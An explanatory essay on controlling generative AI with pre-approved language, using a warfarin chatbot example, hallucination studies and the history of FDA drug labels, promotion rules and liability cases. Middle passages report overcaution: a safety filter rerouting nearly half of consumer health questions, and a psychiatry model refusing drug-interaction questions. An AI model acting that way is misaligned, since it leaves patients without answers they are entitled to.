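# Regulated pre-approved language as a way to deploy generative AI

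## What pre-approved language is, and why it is proposed for generative models

Pre-approved language is wording, a set of categories or a template that someone with authority has accepted before anyone uses it. Several regulated fields depend on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text of a drug's label, the prescribing information that comes with the drug. Supervisors at brokerage firms approve advertisements before customers see them, and radiologists close a mammogram report with one of a fixed set of categories. The proposal for generative AI is that a model should give only answers that a responsible person has already accepted, or write only within limits that such a person has set, when a wrong sentence can injure someone or cost them their savings.

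A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask a drug company's chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The warfarin label, as reproduced on the drug-label website NDCList, lists ibuprofen among the drugs that raise the risk of bleeding and advises close monitoring of patients who take both. *Pharmaceutical interventions in self-medication*, a study of community pharmacies, reports 158 interventions for possible drug interactions. Ibuprofen was involved in 50 of them, more than any other drug, and it interacted mainly with anticoagulants such as warfarin.

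A competent pharmacist could answer the question in two sentences. A language model usually could too, but the way it produces those sentences is a problem.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, from which it acquires what EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science*, a guide from the European Medicines Agency, describes as statistical correlations between tokens. Given the question and the answer so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and starts again. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which $z_i$ is the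 score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

To illustrate how a language model samples its output, suppose only two tokens can follow "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin is": "risky", with an invented score of 2, and "fine", with an invented score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "risky" about 73% of the time and "fine" about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the split is about 88% to 12%. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) says that at a temperature of zero the model, in theory, always chooses the top-scoring token. An unlucky draw early in a sentence can change everything that follows.

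In practice, a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the makeup of a batch can affect a reply. A provider can also replace the model with a new version under the same name. Earlier tests cited in the same paper found that accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. Engineers can remove the batching effect with specially written code, but this makes wrong answers repeatable as well as right ones.

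In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three public chatbots 150 respiratory questions in July 2026 and again about ten days later. Physicians judged that both answers would lead a patient to do the same thing for 94.0% of the questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Major safety errors, such as false reassurance despite warning signs, appeared in 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% of the first-round answers, respectively. A third of the questions described emergencies, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors.

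Answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, asked three chatbots in March 2025 whether a patient on warfarin may drink alcohol. ChatGPT-4.5 allowed one or two drinks occasionally. DeepSeek-V3 put the limit for most people at one a day, and Gemini Pro 2.5 gave no number and referred the patient to a doctor. Two pharmacists, who did not know which chatbot had written which answer, gave all three 4 out of 5 for accuracy. A company offering a chatbot under its own name would presumably rather choose one of these answers, have a doctor check it, and use it every time.

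### Hallucination, and what retrieval does about it

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Researchers also use the word for a statement that the documents given to the model do not support, even if it is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

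Their explanation is statistical. Imagine the task of sorting candidate statements into valid and invalid. Any model that writes text can also do this sorting, by checking whether it assigns a statement a probability above some threshold. Errors in sorting therefore imply errors in writing, and Kalai and colleagues derive, up to small correction terms,

$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}.$$

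Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model is bad at both recognizing and generating correct ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with no further training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could in principle teach it to output "I don't know". But most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score.

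Kalai and colleagues point out that a model makes no such errors if it always outputs "I don't know", or if it memorizes an error-free corpus and recites it. Pre-approved language in its strictest form is a deliberate attempt to build the second kind of model. Such a model can answer a narrower range of questions, and a sentence it recites can be true and still fail to answer the question.

The more common remedy is retrieval. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a version close to the warfarin case in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*. A small open model reviewed 213 prescriptions twice, once from its training alone and once with the relevant parts of each drug's package insert in the prompt. With retrieval,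 the number of prescriptions with a hallucination fell from 42 (19.7%) to 10 (4.7%). Eight of the remaining ten were errors about drug interactions, which is what the warfarin patient is asking about, and these were mostly cases where the patient took more than two drugs.

Retrieval supplies the right text but doesn't force the model to keep to it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about research papers and measured faulty references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. Web search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower share of unsupported claims with search, at 29.5%. The questions were deliberately hard, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

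*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a rarer kind of evidence, from everyday use, by reporting a field test of a Korean financial service that already relied on retrieval. Assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224, which extrapolates to about 21.9% of all answers if the examined ones were typical of the flagged ones. In 65 of the 224, the model gave an answer even though the retrieved documents did not contain one. Another 73 contained invented details.

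### Three questions to ask of any control

Pre-approval means relying on something a person has examined rather than on how a model usually behaves. The protection this gives depends on what that person approves, who they are, and whether the control applies before or after anything is said.

Approval can apply to a sentence, a category, a topic, a speaker or a whole system. Approval of a speaker is the most familiar kind. A pharmacist's license, for example, permits advice that nobody has reviewed in advance, but it does not guarantee correct advice. *Assessment of community pharmacists' knowledge, attitudes, awareness, and practice-related responses*, a survey in the northern West Bank, found that 69.9% of pharmacists correctly answered that ibuprofen is not safe alongside the newer anticoagulants.

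Drug labels are at the strict end, because FDA approves the exact sentences before the drug goes on sale. Company disclosure is much looser. Securities law fixes the topics that a listed company must cover in its annual report, but the company chooses the words, and regulators and courts mostly deal with bad wording after investors have read it. At a brokerage, a qualified supervisor inside the firm approves or rejects an advertisement before it goes out. For structured clinical reports, a professional body typically sets a fixed list of terms or categories in advance, and the physician picks the entry that fits the patient without needing approval for that choice.

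Unlike pre-approved language, a content filter blocks forbidden material and lets everything else through without anyone having approved it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had a filter for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the filter rerouted 243 of 500 consumer health questions, or 48.6%, to another model. It rerouted a question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips but let through the same question about high blood pressure. The rerouted questions were not refused, since the other model may well have answered them, but no one checked the answer to either question about blue lips.

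A disclaimer does not change the advice it accompanies. Xiao and colleagues observe that it does not remove the risk when the main recommendation is unclear or inappropriate. Liability may well make a company more careful, but the company pays for harm only after it has happened, when the patient has already taken the ibuprofen.

### Rigidity, workarounds and enforcement

Any form of pre-approval can fail, and three tests bring out most of the ways.

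A control that limits a model to approved text is too rigid when that text is outdated, missing or unsuited to the case. In a mild example from *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), MIND, a psychiatry model built to be conservative, generally could not answer questions about drug interactions. Its developers consider it appropriate to leave such questions to clinicians. That may be appropriate, but it leaves patients without an answer when they can't reach a clinician, such as late at night.

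A workaround lets people say what they need or want to say outside the controlled channel. For example, a patient might give up on a company's chatbot and ask a general one, or an employee might explain over the phone what the approved text leaves out. Enforcement concerns whether anyone notices a breach and what happens to those responsible. A rule that every answer must match an approved text has little effect if nobody reads the transcripts.

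For the warfarin question, the different controls would permit very different replies. The quoted wording is illustrative.

| Control | What the chatbot could output |
|---|---|
| Fixed wording, as on a drug label | The label's own sentences about drugs that raise bleeding risk, with ibuprofen in the list |
| Consistency standard, which leaves the words free so long as they agree with an approved text | "Ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely while you take warfarin. Ask your doctor or pharmacist before you take any." |
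| Required topics, as in company disclosure | Any answer that covers bleeding risk, in whatever words the model produces |
| Pre-use approval, as at a brokerage | An answer that a named reviewer signed off earlier or, failing that, a handover to a person |
| Closed vocabulary, as in a clinical report | One entry from a fixed list, such as "Known interaction: contact your prescriber" |
| System approval, which covers a whole product on evidence about its behavior | Whatever the model writes, once the product has passed |

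The strictest control may not give the best reply. The label's advice to monitor closely is meant for a prescriber who may have reasons to combine the two drugs, but a patient could easily read it as permission to combine them. The net impression, or what the reader takes from the whole, would then be wrong even though each sentence was accurate. The plain-language version in the second row serves the patient better, but someone or something must judge whether its wording agrees with the label's.

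### A proposal, not a rule

Using pre-approved language to deploy generative models is a proposal that combines existing practices, some of which are already sold commercially. Swoop's *Navigating Digital Interaction in Pharma*, for example, advertises chatbots that respond with information approved by a drug company's medical, legal and regulatory reviewers. Engineers also know how to make a model select from a store of approved answers, called a response library, and how to block any token that a template does not allow, a technique called constrained decoding.

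FDA's most recent statement on generative AI in medical devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not require any of this. The agency released the discussion paper on August 18, 2026 to collect comments, and Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that it is neither draft nor final guidance. Its 26 questions cover risk assessment, evaluation before marketing, monitoring afterwards, master files for foundation models, and agentic systems. The law firm Covington adds in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive vision for such devices. The paper does not represent the views of securities regulators or authorities outside the United States, and a drug company's chatbot may fall under the rules on drug promotion whether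 or not it counts as a device.

According to FDA's announcement, the paper discusses a competency assessment for these products, loosely inspired by how physicians are trained and evaluated. Such an assessment would be much closer to licensing a physician than to approving a product's wording in advance.

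## Drug labels, where a regulator fixes the wording

Unlike a sentence generated by a chatbot, the passage about ibuprofen in the warfarin label has an author, an editor and a set procedure for changing it. A US drug label can run to dozens of pages and is written more for doctors and pharmacists than for patients. FDA must approve almost every word. Over its long history, this system has failed in several ways that a store of approved chatbot answers probably would too.

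### From a company's draft to approved text

The company that wants to sell the drug writes the first draft of the label. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a handbook chapter for regulatory staff, lists what the company submits to FDA: the prescribing information in a structured electronic format, any required patient labeling, and the packaging.

Federal regulations, not the drug company, set a label's layout. FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* (2006) revised the two rules that govern it, sections 201.56 and 201.57 of the federal drug regulations. A label in the newer format opens with a short summary called Highlights. Numbered sections follow in a fixed order and include dosage, contraindications (when the drug should not be used), warnings and precautions, adverse reactions, and drug interactions. Many older drugs keep an earlier format, set out in *Specific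 requirements on content and format of labeling* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

A sentence's position on a drug label also indicates how severe the risk is. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) explains that the most severe risks belong in a boxed warning at the top, less severe ones under warnings and precautions, and the rest under adverse reactions.

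A drug label needs stronger evidence to claim a benefit than to warn of a risk. Section 201.57 requires a warning once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a harm, even if the link is not proven. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* bars any claim of benefit, even an implied one, that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness.

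FDA's reviewers then mark up the draft and exchange revisions with the company until both sides accept the text. Companies write the drafts, but only FDA has authority over the final content, according to a workshop report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. When FDA approves the drug, it also approves that text.

### Changing the text later

New evidence arrives as soon as many people take the drug. Section 201.56 requires the company to update a label that has become inaccurate, false or misleading. eCFR's *Procedures for submission of a supplement to an approved application* allows only the company that holds the approval to submit a change. A doctor or university that finds an error can publish the finding or petition FDA, but can't edit the label.

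How quickly a change takes effect depends on its type. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets out three routes. An NDA is a new drug application, the kind brand-name companies file.

| Change | What the company does | When the new text can go out |
|---|---|---|
| Most changes, including a new use, a weaker warning and nearly any edit to the Highlights | Submits the change and waits | After FDA approves it |
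| A new or stronger warning, contraindication or safe-dosing instruction that reflects newly acquired information, or the removal of a false or unsupported claim | Submits the change, marked "Changes Being Effected" | As soon as FDA receives it |
| An editorial or similarly minor correction | Describes it in the next annual report | Immediately |

A company can therefore strengthen a warning in a day but normally needs permission to soften one. That makes sense for any single change, because a missing warning is more likely to kill someone than an unnecessary one, but over many years the rule pushes labels toward more warnings. A company can also add a warning to the body of the label at once but must wait for approval to put it in the Highlights, so the summary that a busy doctor reads may lag behind the full text. When a company makes a substantive change by any route, it must promptly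 update its advertising to match.

FDA long had less power over changes to a drug's label than over the original text. According to the National Academies' report, the agency could request a change, but a company could lawfully refuse, leaving FDA with the drastic option of withdrawing the drug. Congress closed most of that gap in 2007. FDA can now notify a company of a safety problem, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why the label doesn't need it. If they can't agree, FDA can order the change.

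### The European product summary

The European Union's counterpart to the US label is the summary of product characteristics. The company drafts it from a European Medicines Agency template that fixes the headings, their numbers and some complete sentences. For example, interactions always go in section 4.5, and a standard sentence describes a tablet with less than 23 milligrams of sodium as essentially "sodium-free". Regulators still review everything specific to the drug.

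Europe also has an emergency route. A company that learns of a new danger can impose an urgent safety restriction, which takes effect unless the authorities object within 24 hours. The company then formally applies to change the text. For the European patient leaflet, companies must also consult patients to make sure it is clear and easy to use, a check that would suit a chatbot well. The US procedure for prescribing information focuses on whether each sentence is accurate.

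### How labels fall behind

On November 9, 2026, the FDA required the makers of all GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, to warn of a rare eye condition that can cause permanent loss of vision in one eye (FDA, 2026). *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s* (Coffey, 2026) reports that the order followed an investigation by the agency and covers 12 products. The oldest dates from 2005.

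In July 2024, researchers in Boston reported a link between the condition and semaglutide, the ingredient in Ozempic. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee concluded in June 2025 that the condition was a very rare side effect of semaglutide and asked for a change to the European texts. The US order came 17 months after that. Some of the delay is defensible, since the Boston study drew on patients at a single specialist center and the FDA's order covers the whole drug class. But in the meantime, a chatbot restricted to the US labels would have had no approved warning to give a patient who asked about sudden loss of vision.

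Warnings can take much longer to remove. CancerNetwork's *FDA Removes Black Box Warning for Breast Cancer and Other Indications* traces the warnings on menopausal hormone therapy to the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial that reported in 2002. FDA changed the labels of the whole class in January 2003. In November 2025, it announced that it would remove the boxed warnings, after an expert panel it had convened in July recommended this (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*).

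In February 2026 FDA approved new labels for six menopausal hormone therapy products, removing cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning. The agency's argument rests partly on age, citing randomized studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer fractures and fewer deaths from any cause. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Approves Drug Labeling Changes to 6 Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) notes that estrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep their boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining.

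Three estradiol patches followed on October 30, bringing the total to nine products, as EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports. FDA was still reviewing submissions from the 29 companies that had proposed changes. So for most of 2026, two very similar hormone products could carry different boxed warnings, depending on which companies' submissions FDA had finished reviewing. EconoTimes also relays criticism from The Guardian's coverage that FDA had not convened an advisory committee, and a warning from Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, that broad changes could make real harms less visible to women with a history of hormone-sensitive cancer.

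Instructions on a label can also become outdated. Until the fall of 2026, the label for risankizumab, a drug for psoriasis and related diseases, included an instruction to evaluate every patient for tuberculosis before treatment. *FDA Label Change Drops Mandatory TB Screening for Risankizumab* (Smith, 2026) explains that the new text advises clinicians to consider an evaluation and use their judgment. A chatbot can easily recite the old instruction, but the new one requires a judgment about the particular patient, which no stored sentence contains.

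The labels of old cancer drugs often omit uses that later research has established. Oncologists follow newer guidelines instead, since doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for uses its label omits. Only one company may submit an update to the label, and it has little reason to pay for the work once cheap generics have taken most of the sales. The FDA eventually started a program, Project Renewal, to do much of the work itself. The program's first new label, for capecitabine, came in December 2022, about 24 years after the drug's approval. It added uses that oncologists had already adopted, such as treatment after surgery for pancreatic cancer.

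Related drugs can also have different warnings. *Warnings for serious adverse events in drug labelling* compared 176 drugs in 20 classes, which were chosen from the best-selling drugs of 2008. In nine classes, some drugs had a boxed warning that others lacked. Seven of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons, and the reason became a boxed warning on other drugs in the class in only two of those cases. Drugs in one class can carry different risks, so some of these differences are probably justified, but the study doesn't separate those from oversights.

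### Too many warnings

A label can also fail by including too much. Jon Duke and colleagues measured this in a 2011 study that Psychiatric News describes. They downloaded every drug label on DailyMed, the federal label website, on one day in December 2009. Software that had proved 94% accurate in an earlier test extracted the side effects from 5,602 labels. The median label listed 49 different side effects and the mean was 69.8, but 588 labels listed more than 150 and one listed 525.

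FDA's 2006 reform tried to discourage listing every reported event, however rare or minor. Duke and colleagues concluded that it did not appear to have worked, since newer drugs had significantly more side effects on their labels than older ones. But a snapshot from a single day is weak evidence about the effect of a reform, and newer drugs may have longer lists because companies now record side effects more thoroughly in trials. The count measures how much a prescriber has to read, but it doesn't distinguish real risks from coincidences.

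Staffa, a speaker quoted in the National Academies' report, says companies fear being held liable for missing a possible interaction. A company risks little by listing one more side effect but could be sued for leaving it out. In a commentary on Duke's study, the pharmacists Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo called for tests of whether health care providers can understand and use labels. UCSF School of Pharmacy, where both worked, summarized their main request as prioritization. A chatbot's response library would face the same pressure to add warnings. If reviewers are blamed for omissions but never for clutter, the approved answer about ibuprofen will grow until patients stop reading before they reach the information they need.

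### Whether prescribers act on a warning

A warning has no effect unless it changes what someone does. Pink Sheet's *Black Box Warnings Should Be Simplified For Better Compliance, Study Finds* covers research that called for clearer, simpler boxed warnings so that physicians would follow them more often. The most heated dispute over the practical effects of a warning concerns antidepressants for young people.

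The warning has a firm basis. FDA pooled placebo-controlled trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thinking or behavior about twice as often on antidepressants as on placebo (relative risk 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). No child in the trials died by suicide, but most trials had excluded patients who were actively suicidal. FDA announced a boxed warning in October 2004 to get doctors to watch these patients more closely, and extended it to young adults in 2007.

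Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 whose designs met their criteria for limiting bias. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less care. The Hospitalist reports the review's ranges as declines of 20% to 40% in visits for depression and 20% to 50% in antidepressant use. Drug poisonings and suicides then rose. Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026), in the Cato Institute's *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, go further by blaming the warning for unnecessary deaths and asking FDA to remove it.

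Critics dispute both the measurements and the timing. The review counts poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, had already objected to this measure in an influential 2014 study by Lu and colleagues. Other researchers had found that it catches only about 40% of attempts, and that about a third of such poisonings aren't attempts. Spielmans and colleagues also point out that antidepressant use in Lu's data fell by less than one percentage point. That could still be a large relative fall. For example, a hypothetical drop from 4% of young people to 3.2% is 0.8 percentage points, but a relative fall of 20%.

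*Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (Spielmans and Parry, 2021) cites evidence that prescribing to young people had recovered by 2009. Stone and colleagues, defending the warning in a 2026 Cato Institute article, date the recovery to 2010 to 2012. By their figures, youth suicide rates fell between 2005 and 2007, while prescribing was also falling, and the steep rise among girls began only in 2013 or 2014. This objection about timing holds even though the defenders have a stake in the matter. Two of the Cato article's three authors had worked on FDA's analysis of adult trials, and Goodman, who supports the warning in a 2020 commentary with Storch on *Duty to Warn*, had chaired the committee whose hearings led to it.

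Both sides appeal to Europe, where youth suicide rates have held steady or fallen, but comparisons between whole countries can't settle whether the US warning drives suicides. Stone and colleagues note that European product texts say antidepressants should not be used to treat depression in anyone under 18. This is stricter than the US warning, so they argue that stricter wording can't be driving suicides. In the Cato Institute's *Barriers to Care Remain*, Khan, Arora and Prasad answer that the European text sits among the ordinary precautions, without a box, and leaves doctors free to treat.

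The claim that the warning caused a wave of suicides is weak, mainly because the dates don't fit. The evidence that the warning achieved its purpose is also weak, because the one study that looked for closer monitoring didn't find it. FDA worded the warning carefully but could not control how doctors and parents interpreted it.

The placement of a warning may matter as much as its wording. Stone and colleagues say there is no published evidence that a warning carries less weight outside the box, but the hormone products offer a first hint that it might. Their labels still warn of breast cancer and cardiovascular disease outside the box, yet the US health department says demand for estradiol patches rose after the February changes. Officials had also strongly praised the drugs in public, so the change in placement may not explain the increase.

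### Who can change the text decides who can be sued

A company whose drug injures someone can argue in its defense that the regulator approved the label's wording. This defense is called preemption, because it relies on federal law overriding a conflicting claim under state law. Three Supreme Court decisions have largely settled when it works for drug warnings.

Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, by IV push and the drug reached an artery. The label warned of this danger but didn't rule out the method. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), the manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not both obey FDA and satisfy a Vermont jury that wanted a stronger warning. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the route for immediate safety changes allowed Wyeth to strengthen the label without waiting for FDA approval. To escape liability, Wyeth would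 have needed clear evidence that FDA would have rejected the change.

PLIVA v. Mensing (2011) had the opposite outcome. Gladys Mensing developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years. The Court blocked her claim by five votes to four because a generic's label must match the brand's, so the generic company could not have strengthened the warning by itself. Mensing could have sued if the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug. The majority conceded that this distinction would make little sense to the patients.

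FDA (2013) proposed a rule that would have given generic companies their own way to make immediate safety changes to labels, and a duty to use it. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2018. California's Supreme Court took a different approach in 2017, allowing patients injured by a generic to sue the brand company responsible for the warning the generic had to copy.

Merck v. Albrecht (2019) arose after FDA rejected the wording of a warning about stress fractures that Merck had proposed for its bone drug Fosamax. Patients who later suffered a different kind of thigh fracture sued. The Court held that a company in this position must show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA responded that it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

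### Who would own a model's approved answers

In these cases, whoever has the power to change the words is responsible for them, a rule simple enough to apply to a chatbot. It is usually clear who has that power over a drug label, but this may be harder to determine for a chatbot's answer about warfarin, which might involve a drug company that wrote the underlying label, a vendor that turned it into plain language, a hospital that put the chatbot on its website, and a developer that supplied the model.

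If the vendor's contract forbids the hospital to edit any answer, the hospital is in much the same practical position as the generic company in Mensing. Its pharmacists might notice that an answer is out of date but be unable to correct it, while the vendor, which could correct it, never meets the patients. The hospital couldn't use the generic company's legal defense, though, because a private contract is not federal law and a hospital can refuse to sign it. Federal approval of a whole medical device can block some claims, but that involves a different body of law.

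It would be better to name one owner for each answer, with the power to change it and the duty to keep it current. When a clinician proposes a correction and the owner declines, both should record their reasons, much as drug companies now have an incentive to do under Albrecht. FDA could own answers about drugs when no one else will, but it took most of a year to finish nine hormone labels, and a response library might hold thousands of answers.

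Fixed wording also depends on stable facts. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin will raise the risk of bleeding next year as it does now, so a fixed warning can serve nearly every patient who asks. Fixed wording is poorly suited to deciding whether to test a particular psoriasis patient for tuberculosis, and a chatbot should hand that question to a clinician.

Even stable facts occasionally change, so the owner should be able to add a warning or withdraw an answer the same day, with a reviewer checking the change afterwards. Drug labels have had a similar fast route for decades, but it is almost entirely for adding warnings, and labels have ended up listing hundreds of side effects as a result. A response library would need fixed dates on which someone has to justify each existing warning or remove it.

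## Drug promotion, which must agree with the label

A drug company's ads, websites and sales talks contain many sentences that aren't on the label, and FDA approves few of them in advance. Instead, it applies a consistency standard, under which the company chooses the words but they must agree with the approved text. A chatbot that explained the warfarin label in plain language would need a similar standard, and the record of drug promotion gives some idea of how well people can apply one.

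### What counts as agreeing with the label

In *Medical Product Communications That Are Consistent With the FDA-Required Labeling*, a nonbinding guidance, FDA (2018) explains how it judges a claim that goes beyond the label. The claim must pass three tests:

- It doesn't conflict with the label on the disease, the patients, the dose or the way of using the drug.
- It doesn't increase the potential for harm compared with the label.
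- The label's directions are enough for someone to use the drug safely and effectively in the way the claim suggests.

A claim that fails any of these is inconsistent with the label. FDA's examples show that a claim can fail without contradicting the approved text.

| Claim | What the label contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An antidepressant shows an effect at two weeks | Nothing about effects before the end of the trial | Can be consistent |
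| Patients can take both daily doses together in the morning | Two doses, 12 hours apart | Inconsistent, because it conflicts with the dosing |
| Patients who tolerate a drug badly should follow a particular schedule, which in fact gives them too little of it | A general remark that doses may need adjusting | Inconsistent, because the label's directions don't make this schedule effective |
| Dogs can switch at once from one arthritis drug to another | Nothing about switching, though the other drug's label calls for a gap | Inconsistent, because it adds a risk that the label doesn't cover |

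The same tests work on the warfarin question. "Ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely while you take warfarin" passes easily. "An occasional ibuprofen is fine if you take it with food" is harder to judge. The label advises monitoring patients who take both drugs but doesn't forbid the combination, so a reviewer looking only for contradictions might approve the sentence. It fails because it encourages patients to take a risk without the monitoring, which a reviewer will recognize only by considering what a patient would do after reading it.

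Claims also need evidence, though less than the label does. FDA accepts studies that fall short of the "substantial evidence" required for approval, as long as they are scientifically appropriate and statistically sound and the company doesn't overstate them. Suppose a trial measured heart attacks, strokes and deaths together and was too small to detect an effect on each one. The company may describe the separate results and explain their limits, but it may not claim a proven effect on strokes, even with a note admitting the study's weakness.

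When a company has submitted a new warning through the fast route for label changes, FDA treats communications that reflect the change as consistent with the label. A chatbot could therefore pass on the warning while FDA is still reviewing the wording.

### Review inside the company

Drug companies generally put an ad through medical, legal and regulatory review before releasing it. A medical reviewer checks the claims against the studies, a regulatory specialist compares them with the label and FDA's rules, and a lawyer looks for other risks, such as lawsuits. The marketing team revises the ad until all three reviewers accept it.

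FDA receives a copy with Form FDA-2253 when the company first uses the piece, so any objection normally comes after patients or doctors have seen it, and can come years later. In July 2026 FDA objected to a video suggesting that patients could use an inhaled antibiotic, the TOBI Podhaler, "in the car" or "anywhere". Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, infer from the video's reference number that the company had been using it since 2022.

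Companies handle doctors' questions separately from promotion. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in kidney failure, or whether it works for a disease that the label doesn't mention, the company's medical information department answers with a standard response document, also called a scientific response document, which summarizes the relevant studies with references. FDA's 2011 draft guidance on such unsolicited questions allows answers about unapproved uses if they go only to the person who asked, keep to the question and come from medical staff rather than the sales force. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, according to FDA's *OPDP Regulatory Information*, a list of its rules and guidances on promotion.

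These documents are the closest existing equivalent of a response library, and they take considerable work to maintain. *Creation of Scientific Response Documents for Addressing Product Medical Information Inquiries* (Lau, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 33 drug companies, of which 16 responded. On average, a company wrote 614 new documents a year, at 8.3 hours each, and updated 1,352, at 3.8 hours each. Those averages imply roughly 10,000 hours a year, or about five full-time staff, with half the time spent on updates. An earlier survey found that a new document took 31 hours and an update 21, which would bring the total closer to 24 staff. Either number is affordable for a large drug company but probably not for a small clinic that wants its own chatbot.

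### Drafting the documents with a language model

Companies in the survey ranked the paraphrasing of studies as the most time-consuming step, followed by checking the paraphrase against the source. Lau and colleagues tried to automate part of this work. They trained simple classifiers to pick out the relevant parts of an article, using sentences that experts had labeled by topic, such as side effects or study design. A summarizing model then shortened the selected text, and GPT-3 reworded the summary.

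The classifiers scored between 0.67 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random sentence on its topic above a random sentence on something else. Scores were lowest for sentences about a trial's end points, the outcomes it was designed to measure.

Three reviewers then judged the reworded texts and disagreed about what made one useful. One preferred texts close in meaning to the original, another also wanted them close in wording, and the third had no clear preference. The researchers counted overlap in wording as a fault because they wanted to avoid plagiarism, but it would be an advantage for pre-approved language.

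One of their published examples compares two diabetes drugs, sitagliptin and glimepiride. The original passage describes a 61-year-old woman on sitagliptin who developed a dangerously low platelet count, which the investigator attributed to the drug. It also reports that patients on glimepiride had more side effects overall, mainly because of low blood sugar. The AI version leaves out both facts, so a doctor reading it would not learn which drug caused more side effects overall. It gives the number of serious events in each group, 16 on sitagliptin and 11 on glimepiride, and describes a cold-like inflammation of the nose and throat as the "only other" common side effect.

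GPT-3 is old, and current models would probably produce a much better summary. The project also tested the feasibility of only parts of the process and didn't produce a complete document. But the error is worth remembering because every number in the faulty version was correct. The omissions came from the summarizing step, before GPT-3 reworded anything, so a reviewer who compared only the last two versions would have missed them.

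### When accurate sentences mislead

FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP), which polices drug advertising, judges an ad largely by its net impression, meaning the message the audience takes from the ad as a whole.

In April 2026 OPDP wrote to Incyte about its website for Niktimvo, a drug for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) summarizes the objections. The site told patients that 75% of people (59 out of 79) had responded to the drug. All 59 responses were partial, but OPDP thought readers would assume they were complete. The page defined partial and complete responses, but OPDP didn't think the definitions corrected that impression.

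The site also promised "fast and lasting responses" and supported this with a figure of 60%, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA lambasts Incyte over ‘misleading’ Niktimvo claims*. OPDP acknowledged that the figure is based on the label, which shows that 60% of responders maintained their response for at least 12 months. But the median response lasted only 1.9 months before the disease progressed, the patient died or a new systemic treatment began. OPDP said the 60% leaves out patients whose disease progressed. Software that checked each number on the website against the label separately would have found the 60% and passed it.

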